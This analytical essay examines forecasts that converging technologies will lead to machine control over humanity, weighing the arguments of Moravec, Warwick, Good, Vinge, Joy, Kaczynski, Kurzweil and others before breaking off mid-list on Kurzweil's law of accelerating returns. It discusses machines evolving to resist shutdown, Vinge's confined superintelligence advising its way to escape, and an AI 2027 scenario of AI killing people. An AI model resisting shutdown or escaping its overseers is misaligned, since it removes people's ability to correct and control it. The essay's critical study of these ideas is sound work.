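# Converging Technologies and the Prediction of Machine Control over Humanity

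## What convergence forecasts are and what machine control would mean

Converging technologies are separate fields that, according to their advocates, together produce results that none produces alone. A convergence forecast is a prediction about society based on several such fields at once. Engineers, futurists and government advisers have made these forecasts since about 2000, drawing on faster computers, more capable robots, genetic engineering and growing knowledge of the brain. Many of the forecasts are modest and concern medicine or manufacturing. Some make the much larger claim that machines will come to run human affairs. "Convergence" and "machine control" have each had several meanings, and nobody can judge whether a forecast establishes this larger claim until both terms are defined.

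### NBIC and GNR

In *Converging Technologies*, a report he drafted for a European Commission expert group, Nordmann (2004) traces the present sense of the phrase "converging technologies" to a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce organised in December 2001. The proceedings, edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation, came out in June 2002 as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Their subtitle listed nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and the four fields are still known by the initials NBIC. Nordmann reprints passages from the proceedings, including a forecast of fast connections between brains and machines that would change factory work and ensure military superiority, and a proposal for a new sense with which a person could "gulp" down a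 book.

In *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, the editors Bainbridge and Roco (2006) group these four fields because all of them involve structures at the nanoscale, the range from 1 to 100 nanometres. The upper end is about a ten-thousandth of the thickness of an American dime. By their figures, a DNA molecule is about 3 nanometres wide, and some transistors on the chips of the day had shrunk to 50. The sacs in which nerve cells store their chemical messengers are also in this range, as are the gaps those messengers cross. If cells, computer chips and brains all have working parts of this size, then tools for seeing and arranging matter at that scale serve all three. They conclude that much of biotechnology is already a variant of nanotechnology.

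This is a good argument about hardware because it explains why one device might touch both a neuron and a circuit, but it doesn't explain what the neuron's activity means. Nordmann objects that engineers who work from the bottom up assume a problem's solution lies at the physical level, whereas thought, meaning and social behaviour arguably come from socialisation. Bainbridge and Roco themselves call cognitive science the least mature of the four fields and place its links to nanoscience "on the horizon". Cognitive science, the field that matters most to any forecast about minds, therefore had the weakest link to the nanoscale, which was supposed to unify all four.

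GNR, which stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, is more than a year older than NBIC. It comes from Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the same three fields. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped them by a danger he thought they shared, which was that an engineered organism or a microscopic robot might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. NBIC instead groups fields that research funders hoped to join. The two lists overlap only partly. For instance, Joy includes artificial intelligence in robotics, while Bainbridge and Roco put part of it under cognitive science.

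### Weak and strong convergence

The word "convergence" has spread well beyond its first users and now serves so many purposes that its meanings need to be separated. Roco (2024), in *Convergence Research*, calls convergence a core strategy of the knowledge society, and the World Economic Forum (2026) offers companies a cycle of "combine, converge, compound".

In weak convergence, fields advance side by side, and progress in one may speed up another. In strong convergence, fields combine to do something that no single field could do. The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter in its science outlook, draws a closely similar distinction between "co-evolution" and "fusion". In co-evolution, one field advances another but the two remain distinct, as when better computing hardware makes AI more powerful. In fusion, knowledge and tools merge so thoroughly that a new field results. Rodríguez's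 *Technological convergence* (2025), a working paper for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, defines convergence in the strong sense, requiring hybrid applications with new capabilities.

An artificial hand that researchers at Lund University in Sweden were developing in 2004 makes the strong sense concrete. Nordmann describes the plan: electrodes or implanted chips pick up signals from muscles or nerves, software turns them into movement, and sensors in the fingers send information about texture back to the brain. Take away the electronics, or the neuroscience, and no such hand is possible. (At that stage patients had learned to steer only a virtual hand.)

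The distinction between weak and strong convergence affects what counts as evidence. Rising curves in four separate fields are evidence of weak convergence at most, because computing power and gene sequencing can both improve for decades without anyone building something that needs both. Only a working technology that combines fields is evidence of strong convergence, and even then the convergence may be small in scale. Bainbridge and Roco contrast the "small-scale" convergence that produced biochemistry and astrophysics with the "global" convergence that they expected in the coming decades. The Lund hand, like biochemistry, is a small-scale case. A dozen such cases would make global convergence more plausible but would not demonstrate it.

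"Convergence" can also mean the merging of people with machines, through implants for example, as it does in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence* (Battaglia, Mei and Dumas, 2018). Two fields of research can merge completely without changing the people who work in them, so a forecast that technologies will merge with each other is not a forecast that people will merge with them.

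Nordmann's group defined converging technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". Someone has to choose that goal, so on this definition convergence is partly a decision about what to fund. The group's examples range from treating obesity to a Norwegian researcher's scheme for waters that produce more salmon, and its list includes genomics, environmental science and economics. The OECD chapter also describes convergence as dependent on human agency, though it acknowledges that technology alone can appear to be driving it.

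### Five outcomes under one name

Machine control means that machines make the most important decisions and people can no longer reverse them. When writers warn of machines taking over, they may mean any of at least five different outcomes, most of which appear in Joy's essay.

The fullest account of dependence in Joy's essay is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people. Joy reprints it from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where he learned who had written it only when he turned the page. He thought the crimes insane but the reasoning worth confronting. Kaczynski imagines machines gaining control without seizing power. People let them make more of their decisions because the results are better. Society meanwhile becomes so complex that people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. In the end, people could still turn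 the machines off, but doing so "would amount to suicide".

A machine that launches a missile has made an irreversible decision, even if an engineer unplugs it a second later. One such act would be a catastrophe but not machine control, which requires that machines make the important decisions in general. Nordmann's group feared a slower process, in which technology blends into the surroundings so well that people stop noticing it, and they surrender freedom and responsibility to a mechanical world that acts for them. People would not appeal against a machine's decision if they did not know a machine had made it.

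Joy takes the outcome of succession from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec argues that when a land bridge joined the Americas, northern placental mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thinks robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to people, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He adds that governments could hold this off, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. In this account, robots could replace people without ever governing them, just as the placentals replaced the marsupials without ruling them.

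Kurzweil expects a merger in which people replace their bodies and brains part by part and finally transfer their minds to machines. Whether anyone would lose control depends on whether the result is still a person. Kurzweil thinks it is and looks forward to near-immortality, but Joy suspects that a robotic existence would be nothing like a human one. Forecasts of computing power will not settle this dispute because it is about personal identity.

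The last outcome is rule by a few people through machines. In Kaczynski's alternative to dependence, a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. For most people this might be as bad as anything on the list, but it is not machine control, because people still make the decisions and other people could in principle take the machines away from them.

Distinguishing these outcomes matters because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Dependence amounts to machine control only when the machines also make the decisions; a city depends on its water pumps, but the pumps don't govern it. A successful brain implant is evidence for merger, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can overrule a machine. Growing concentration of AI in a few companies is evidence for rule by a few, and may even be evidence against machine control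 if the owners keep firm control of their systems.

### Replacing a capacity and transferring control

An aircraft autopilot does a job without being in charge of the aircraft. It can hold height and heading for hours, work that pilots once had to do by hand, but US law leaves authority with the crew. The eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires an airliner to give each pilot a control that quickly disengages the autopilot. The copy of the rule in the FAA's *Flight guidance system* (2022) requires that control to be on both control wheels or their equivalent. It also requires an assessment of what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation.

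For most of a flight, a machine can replace a human capacity without any control passing to it. The fact that machines do the work therefore does not, by itself, show that they are in control.

The autopilot example does not rule out control passing to machines. The disengagement button protects the people on board only because whoever presses it can fly the aircraft. If pilots gradually lost that skill, the button and the regulation would remain, but using either would be disastrous. This is the situation Kaczynski describes, at the scale of a single cockpit. The autopilot also has a narrow task, since somebody else chose the destination. A forecaster has to explain why the working switch, the skill behind it and the legal authority would all fail across a whole society.

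### Kinds of forecast

Statements about the future differ in what they claim, and convergence forecasts often mix several kinds within a page or two.

Extrapolation extends a measured trend beyond the data. Joy does this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and expects machines by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold gain is about twenty doublings, so he is assuming one every eighteen months for thirty years. Until the year before he made this forecast, he had expected the trend to run into physical limits around 2010. He changed his mind because of news of progress in molecular electronics (circuits made from single molecules), a technology still in its infancy, and not because the past data had changed.

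A scenario describes a possible future in order to test plans against it. Nordmann's group wrote four for the Europe of 2020, to find research that would be worthwhile in any of them. The four were alternatives, so it would be wrong to criticize the group because most of them never happened.

Conditional forecasts have the form "if A, then B". Kaczynski's passage is one, though readers easily miss this. He begins by postulating machines that do everything better than people, and the rest of the passage depends on that postulate. Someone could accept every step of his reasoning and still doubt that such machines will ever exist.

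Probabilities are easy to misread when they describe different outcomes. Joy cites two, neither of them for machine control. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of "making it through". If failing to make it through means extinction, Kurzweil's estimate allows any risk below 50 per cent, so someone who put the risk at 40 per cent could agree with both men, even though their estimates sound opposed.

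A deterministic forecast, the strongest kind, holds that an outcome will come whatever people choose. Forecasts often become deterministic through a small, unnoticed change of wording. Participants at the first NBIC conference asked whether visionary work in these fields would have an impact. By the later meetings, Bainbridge and Roco report with approval, the question had become "how and when". This is a mild case, because the participants still wanted to steer the result. Nordmann's report contains a milder one. It treats as certain that converging technologies will shape daily life in Europe, but insists that how they converge is open to choice. Moravec, as Joy reads him, makes the full claim that robots will eventually succeed us and that policy affects only the date. Claims of that kind usually rest on some form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own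 logic and dictates social change.

### The four steps

The route from converging technologies to machine control has four steps:

1. The trends continue.
2. The technologies combine.
3. Machines replace human capacities.
4. Control passes to machines.

A forecast establishes machine control only if all four steps hold. Extrapolation bears only on the first. The second requires more than weak convergence, because the forecasts depend on abilities that no single field has. The third concerns what machines can do in practice, outside a demonstration, and the autopilot shows that it can hold while the fourth fails. Even if each step were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be only about 41 per cent.

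That figure is illustrative and applies only to this route. Machines might gain control another way, such as through advances in AI that do not depend on nanotechnology or genetics. Refuting one step therefore removes the forecaster's proof without showing that machine control will not happen.

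## How the forecasts argue from combined technologies to machine rule

The best-known forecasters of machine rule agreed far more about technology than about who would end up in charge. They thought machines could match human intelligence within decades, and most expected robotics, biotechnology or nanotechnology to give those machines new powers. But a premise about processing speed or gene splicing implies nothing about control, so each forecaster had to add another premise. Some added competition, some dependence, and some an assumption about what machines would want. The fourth step of the argument, from replacing human capacities to taking control, depends entirely on these added premises.

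### Competition and the robot successors

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec starts from culture. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People keep a growing body of knowledge outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers.
2. Each year machines do more of the work of maintaining and extending it.
3. Eventually machines will maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
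4. Human culture will then be able to evolve without human beings.

He concludes that machines will usurp humanity, and that human DNA will have lost an evolutionary race.

Moravec's argument is a convergence argument in the strong sense, because his robot has to see, move and reason at once. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) explains why combining these abilities was hard. His university had built computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the robotics of the day could provide only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces. He expected roboticists to develop perception and movement from the bottom up while AI researchers perfected reasoning, until a single machine had both.

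He based his timetable on hardware. He estimated that matching the human retina takes a billion calculations a second, about the speed of a 1993 supercomputer, and that matching the whole brain would take ten thousand times as many. Since machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, he thought hardware would match the brain in less than fifty years. He predicted four generations of robots, with roughly the abilities of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and a human being, and dated the last to 2030–2040.

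Even if all of this came true, the conclusion would not follow. Step 4 establishes only that culture could continue without people, not that self-sufficient machines would displace them. Moravec needs a separate reason for that. In the later passage that Joy quotes, he argues that robots would make survival too expensive for people, but this holds only in a completely free market.

*The Age of Robots* describes what happens when the market isn't free. The robots are just as capable and take over all productive work, but only people can ever vote. Voters tax the robot companies and pay themselves a pension, lowering the retirement age "towards birth". (Moravec also mentions a plan by James Albus, then head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in the automated industries.) Voters also write the law into the companies' software so that robot corporations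 have no wish to cheat, require law-abiding corporations to suppress outlaws, and break up any company that grows too large. Anyone who wants to become a superintelligent machine has to give up legal standing as a human being and leave Earth.

Moravec's evolutionary story resumes beyond Earth, where there are no voters. Companies orphaned in space rewrite themselves until their built-in laws fade. They compete with former humans, and an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten. Moravec's article thus describes both human rule and machine succession. The machines are the same in each case, and the outcome depends on whether somebody enforces rules on the competition.

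Moravec's description of robot corporations weakens his own case for human rule. To win customers, the corporations build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who write the corporations' laws, and nudging that changes what they buy would presumably change how they vote. His examples of life without work raise a similar doubt. He cites Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour do what robots would do. But ruling families hold most of the power in these countries, so citizens can live comfortably there without having much control over their government.

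He was also less consistent about choice than the 1993 article suggests. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he says that progress "is inflicted on people", as natural evolution is. The Futurist (1999) reported that by his 1999 book *Robot*, he was musing that robots might keep people as pets or like animals in a nature preserve.

### Superior intelligence and the off switch

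Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University, made a simpler argument in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He argued that people dominate the earth because they are more intelligent than anything else on it, and that machines will become more intelligent than people and therefore dominate them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) shares the first premise, and in *Superintelligence* he also credits humanity's position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. This plausibly explains how people came to dominate other animals. Warwick needs the stronger claim that the most intelligent party always wins, but an example in his own article suggests that a more intelligent party can lose if it lacks power. He imagines the birth of a superhuman with a thousand times normal brain power, and says that ordinary people could drop this person in the Thames at night and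 sleep soundly afterwards.

Warwick seems to have noticed the gap. When Christopher asked for his evidence in the interview *Kevin Warwick*, he replied that human dominance rests on intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it", and that something superior in both respects would "most likely" be in control. This version of the argument is much better, but the whole dispute is now about how machines would get that power.

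Warwick's answer is partly economic. In his book *March of the Machines*, he argues that firms automate because it pays, which puts machines in charge of more and more work. He also gives a military reason. Suppose a country connects its missiles and pilotless aircraft to a network that responds to attack without waiting for a human order. If the enemy has a similar network, each side has a reason to fire first, and the side with the more intelligent network wins. Neither side dares switch its own machines off, because that would leave it defenceless. Warwick thinks the Internet already can't be switched off either, because too many people depend on it.

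The arms race is the strongest part of Warwick's case because it explains why people might hand over a decision they would rather keep. But it doesn't show that they can never take the decision back. Each country is trapped only while the other keeps its network running, and the two can in principle disarm together. Warwick evidently believed this too. According to the publisher's description, *March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) proposes an urgent anti-proliferation treaty, which would be pointless if machine rule were certain.

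The book also contains an argument that machines could come to resist being turned off without anyone designing them to. If machines modify themselves and some happen to change towards a "will to survive", those are more likely to stay running. This is natural selection applied to software, and it requires machines that vary and pass on their changes while their owners fail to intervene. But owners also select, because customers return robots that won't switch off and buy more of the kind that will. Moravec expected household robots to become agreeable in this way. Which kind of selection would be stronger is an empirical question, and Warwick is an unreliable guide to it because he readily sees motives in machines. For example, he wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him who was the better player.

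His newspaper article ends with a smaller error. He tells readers to be ready for slavery once machines reach a level of intelligence *comparable* to that of humans, but on his own premise, equal intelligence should leave neither side in control. He was more careful when he told The Independent that a takeover was possible and that it would be crazy to rule it out, which almost nobody needs to dispute.

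### The runaway and the race

The argument that machines will improve themselves beyond human reach comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

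Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition guarantees a better designer than any human being, but it doesn't determine how much each redesign adds. Suppose the first redesign adds 20 per cent to the machine's original ability, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains are then 20, 10, 5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 40 per cent, however many rounds follow. His premises also allow each gain to be larger than the last, in which case there is no such ceiling and Good is right.

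Good also did not conclude that machines would rule. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Everything he says about danger or safety depends on whether the machine is docile, but his argument for an intelligence explosion has no premise about docility.

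Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, took Good's explosion and removed the docility. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, objects that a machine of Good's kind would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He combines acceleration, the explosion and competition in one argument:

1. If hardware keeps improving, superhuman intelligence will exist within about thirty years.
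2. Once it drives progress, progress speeds up, and this includes the creation of still greater intelligence.
3. Nobody can prevent this, because every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever adopts it.
4. Nobody can confine the result.

So, shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives, the human era ends.

Vinge gives a good reason to doubt the first premise. At a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, most participants thought hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could mean that computers of the time were ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In that case, Vinge says, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware would level off, and there would be no runaway. *Talk for USENIX'05,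 April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) presents the singularity as one of several scenarios, including one in which hardware reaches a plateau.

Competition supports less than Vinge claims. As he says, a ban in one country may well mean that someone else builds the machine first. That is a reason to expect the machine to be built, but the prediction that people will lose control of it depends on the fourth premise. To support that premise, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, so the prisoner could spend ten years composing helpful advice during a five-minute conversation. Eventually, some of that advice would lead to the prisoner's escape.

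The thought experiment is convincing if the guard acts on whatever the prisoner suggests, but less convincing if guards reject advice they can't check or have fast machines of their own to check it. Vinge would answer that such caution costs money, and that less cautious competitors would win. He makes the same argument against building strict rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour dangerous machines. His premise about confinement therefore depends on his premise about competition, and restraining competition would weaken both.

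Vinge doesn't conclude that machines will rule. Three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve people: computer networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and improvements to the biological brain. The rulers might therefore be former human beings. Vinge calls the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He had hoped it would be safer than AI but decided he couldn't promise that, partly because one of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite.

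Vinge holds that the singularity will happen if it can, but that people are free to set the initial conditions and so make it less hostile. He therefore does not treat its character as predetermined, and its character is what matters to anyone worried about control.

### Dependence without a machine that wants anything

Joy's essay contains two arguments that readers tend to confuse, and only one leads to machine control. His own argument, which does not, is about technologies that can copy themselves and that individuals could misuse with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. An accident or a malicious act might then destroy a great deal, possibly including the human species. A plague made by a terrorist would fit this argument, even though it involves no decisions by machines.

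Joy's argument for a robot species is weaker. He reasons that computers a million times as powerful will make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it is "only a small step" to a robot that makes evolved copies of itself. But Joy, who spent his career on software, reports that it is fragile and that he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. More powerful hardware wouldn't obviously solve these problems. The second step is also large, because a robot that copies itself needs chips, motors and metals, and therefore either the human economy or a complete replacement for it.

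The second argument is Kaczynski's, in which people come to rely on machine decisions until turning the machines off would do too much harm. Of these arguments, it comes closest to establishing machine control as the previous section defined it. It doesn't require a robot army, an intelligence explosion, or machines that want anything.

The argument's weakest premise is that people lose every means of correcting the machines. People might be unable to run a power grid by hand and still be able to replace one control program with another, just as patients who can't operate on themselves can still change surgeons. Machines would gain control only if people couldn't make such replacements either, because all the available machines share a fault or because nobody can tell which one is better. Kaczynski asserts that the decisions will become too complex, but he doesn't discuss whether people could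 judge the results. He also allows that a small elite might rule instead, so he predicts machine rule in only one of the outcomes he considers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds an account of institutions to the dependence argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes and purchases. As AI takes over labour and thinking, institutions stop needing people, and people lose that influence. The losses also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer rely on human workers can press governments for rules that suit them, and a culture increasingly made by AI may teach people to accept the change. The result is an irreversible loss of human influence,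 which happens without any AI system rebelling.

This argument challenges Moravec's confidence that voters would control robot companies through taxes and law. Kulveit and colleagues would ask why a state that draws its revenue from machines, and relies on them to keep order, would go on obeying its voters. Moravec might reply that the machines enforcing the law would be built to obey voters. The question is then whether people can specify and preserve that obedience while they still have the power to insist on it.

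*Gradual Disempowerment* warns of a risk, and its conclusion depends on further premises that may turn out false. Institutions would have to drift away from human interests faster than people notice and respond. The drift would also have to be hard to reverse at every stage, because otherwise the loss of influence could be temporary. Still, the paper explains how control could pass to machines through many decisions that each look sensible, which Warwick and Vinge don't attempt to do.

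Joy took his worries about merging with robots to Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was probably right about how the changes would feel, but according to the dependence argument, people lose control by getting used to them.

Joy denied that the outcome was settled. He wanted scientists and governments to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and pointed to the US decision to abandon biological weapons as proof that this is possible. He also complained that humanity was entering the century with no plan and no brakes. That complaint was about politics in 2000, and it does not rule out controls being introduced later.

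### Merger, enhancement and the hopeful forecasts

Kurzweil starts from the same three technologies as Joy but looks forward to the future he predicts. He dates it by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technological progress is exponential. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that genetics will keep people healthy long enough to benefit from nanotechnology. Microscopic robots in the brain will then connect neurons to computers. The non-biological part of each person's intelligence will grow until it predominates, so people will become machines rather than be displaced by them.

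Reconstructed, the argument is that people will add machine parts to their minds step by step, and that each step preserves the person, so the resulting minds will still be people and rule by them will be rule by people. This argument has the same difficulty as the old puzzle about a ship whose owner replaces it plank by plank: many small steps may each preserve identity and still add up to something else. Vinge, who was sympathetic to the idea, asked what fellow-feeling a greatly expanded mind could have with the person it once was.

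If the non-biological part of a merged person does most of the thinking, whoever writes or updates its software can influence what that person wants. The merger therefore guarantees human control only if the wearer controls the software, which is a further assumption about its design and ownership. Kurzweil's conclusion also leaves out people who decline to merge. Moravec's policy covered both groups, but it would exile one of them to space.

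The 2002 NBIC proceedings are more hopeful still, and less radical. In the passages that Nordmann reprints, direct links between brains and machines serve factories and armies that people continue to run. Control doesn't pass to machines because the proceedings treat them throughout as equipment, which is also an assumption. Warwick saw military automation as leading to machines that make the decision to fire, while the proceedings present it as a route to military superiority.

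Forecasts of this modest kind are still appearing. The futurist Amy Webb's *Convergence Outlook* (2026) is about what combined technologies mean for business, not about who will rule. A person can believe firmly in convergence without holding any view on machine control.

### One set of technologies, several rulers

The table sets the forecasts side by side. The entries for Moravec's free market and for Kaczynski follow the passages in Joy's essay.

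| Forecast | Technologies combined | What machines replace | Who rules at the end | Does the author call it inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, with voters in charge | Robotics and AI | All productive work | Voters on Earth; machines and former humans in space | Automation, more or less; the rest depends on law |
| Moravec, with a free market | Robotics and AI | Human labour, then human beings | Robots, with no people left to govern | Yes in the long run, though governments can delay it |
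| Warwick | AI, computer networks and automated weapons | Human intelligence and military decisions | Machines | Yes in his 1997 article, but he also proposes a treaty |
| Vinge | AI, networks, brain–computer links and biology, as alternatives | Human intellect as the source of progress | Superhuman minds, possibly former people | Yes, if it is technically possible |
| Joy | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Possibly the human species | Perhaps nobody | No |
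| Kaczynski | Intelligent machines of any kind | All work and the difficult decisions | Machines or a tiny elite | No; people "might easily" drift into it |
| Kurzweil | Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Human bodies and brains, part by part | People merged with machines | He expects the merger but gives survival only better than even odds |
| NBIC proceedings | Nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science | Little; machines extend human abilities | People | Machine rule is not part of the forecast |
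| Good | AI alone | Human intellect, including machine design | People, if the machine is docile | The explosion yes, loss of control no |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI alone | Labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state | Institutions that no longer answer to people | No |

Joy and Kurzweil use the same three fields, and Joy accepted Kurzweil's expectations about computing power, yet Joy foresees possible extinction and Kurzweil near-immortality. They disagree about whether replicating technologies will escape control and whether a mind moved into a machine is still a person. Further measurements of transistors or genomes could not settle these questions.

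Moravec also reaches conflicting conclusions, and he changes only the rules of the market, not the technology. If the same technological premises are compatible with both rule by voters and extinction, they can't establish either outcome. Capable machines are still necessary for machine control in all these accounts, though not sufficient in any of them. Without such machines, the dependence Kaczynski describes would never begin, and the competitors in Vinge's race would have nothing to win.

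### Whether the argument needs convergence

The machine in Good's explosion argument has no body, and he doesn't mention genes or nanoscale devices there. In 1951 Alan Turing had already predicted, from AI alone, that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this remark in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues base their case for catastrophic risk on Good's explosion in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

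In most current takeover arguments, AI comes first and then uses the other technologies as tools. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is typical. In its worse ending, AI systems direct a robot economy and then kill people with engineered pathogens. Joy feared that people might misuse robotics and biotechnology or cause accidents with them, whereas in *AI 2027* a superintelligent AI develops whatever technologies it needs.

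A convergence forecast depends on all of its technologies succeeding, so every additional field is another thing that can go wrong. Vinge's essay needs only one of its four routes to succeed, and he cites their number as a reason for confidence. Having several routes does improve the odds, but by less than he suggests, because by his own account three of the four depend largely on better computer hardware. If hardware improved less than expected, all three would suffer.

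Even without convergence, a machine that can only think still needs a way to act in the physical world, which is the point of Warwick's remark about power. It could use robots, or it could work through people, who already carry out instructions that arrive on a screen. Warwick thought that networks without weapons would be "limited" to running the banks, the stock exchange and trade. By the dependence argument, those activities already involve a large share of the decisions that matter.

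The evidence relevant to a forecast therefore depends on its argument. If molecular manufacturing never works, one of Joy's three dangers disappears, and so do the robots Kurzweil expects in the bloodstream, but the arguments of Good and of Kulveit and colleagues are unaffected. A successful brain implant or cheaper genome sequencing does not support an argument from AI alone. Progress in computing is the only trend that nearly all the forecasts depend on.

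## What the measured trends show and what extending them assumes

Forecasts of machine rule start from measured growth, usually in computing. The measurements are mostly sound, but extending them is uncertain because the data so far can look the same whether growth will continue or is about to level off.

### Why early growth hides its ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. The formula is

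y(t) = C·e^(kt)

where C is the starting value and k the growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69/k.

An S-curve has a ceiling as well, here called L. For the commonest S-curve, the logistic, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give the speed of growth as

dy/dt = k·(1 − y/L)·y

While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth stops. The solution is y(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀))), where t₀ is the midpoint, the time when y is half of L and growing fastest.

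When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by p/(1 − p) times the S-curve's current value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How much higher the matching exponential is |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, thinks most people would call an exponential curve and an S-curve clearly different when the gap between them reaches 15 per cent. By then the technology has already reached about a seventh of its ceiling. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, ordinary measurement error would hide the gap, but the gap then widens quickly. If a technology is doubling every year at that point, it reaches half its ceiling in a little over four years, and the exponential forecast is then double the true figure.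 After about four more years, the forecast is twenty times the true figure.

In practice an exponential and an S-curve are even harder to tell apart, because a forecaster adjusts the exponential to fit the data. Modis found that an exponential fits US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does. The two curves diverged only when cumulative production had reached about 20 per cent of the S-curve's ceiling.

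Fitting an S-curve from the start doesn't solve the problem, because early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate and almost none about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then slow down. Before that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements couldn't show whether the ceiling was 1 or 5. Similarly, if enthusiasts buy a new product first and cautious people behave differently, early sales don't indicate how many cautious people will buy it later.

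Noisy data also bias fitted S-curves, which tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes a study of 35,000 fits to simulated data and explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. One S-curve forecast published in July 2020 put total worldwide COVID-19 infections at about 14 million. By September 2021 the true number was at least ten times as high.

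So a sceptic who fits an S-curve and predicts a nearby ceiling has evidence as weak as an enthusiast who extends the exponential. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from outside the fitted curve, such as from physical limits or, in an epidemic, from the size of the population.

Early growth is also not always exponential. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) examined four systems in which new items replace old ones. The early growth of between 74 and 99 per cent of the items followed a power law, and that of at most 20 per cent followed an exponential. Under a power law such as y = t³, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, even though the quantity has no ceiling. Such a quantity grows eightfold between years 10 and 20, but extending its year-10 growth rate would give a twentyfold increase.

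A good fit over a long period doesn't guarantee that a trend can be extended reliably, either. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) plotted the functional size of genomes against the dates when the main groups of organisms appeared. The points fit an exponential curve in which genome size doubles every 376 million years. Extending the curve back to a single base pair, the smallest unit of genetic code, puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov and Gordon conclude that life came from elsewhere, while other biologists have proposed that early evolution was faster. The fit doesn't show which explanation is right, because about half of the curve lies before the first bacteria, where there are no data.

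### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies level off. His claim is about what happens next. As set out in Kurzweil (2001), *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the argument is roughly this:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technological, produces better methods, and the next stage uses them.
2. Progress therefore speeds up.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which speeds it up again.
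4. Any one method, or "paradigm", grows exponentially until it is exhausted, and then a new paradigm takes over.

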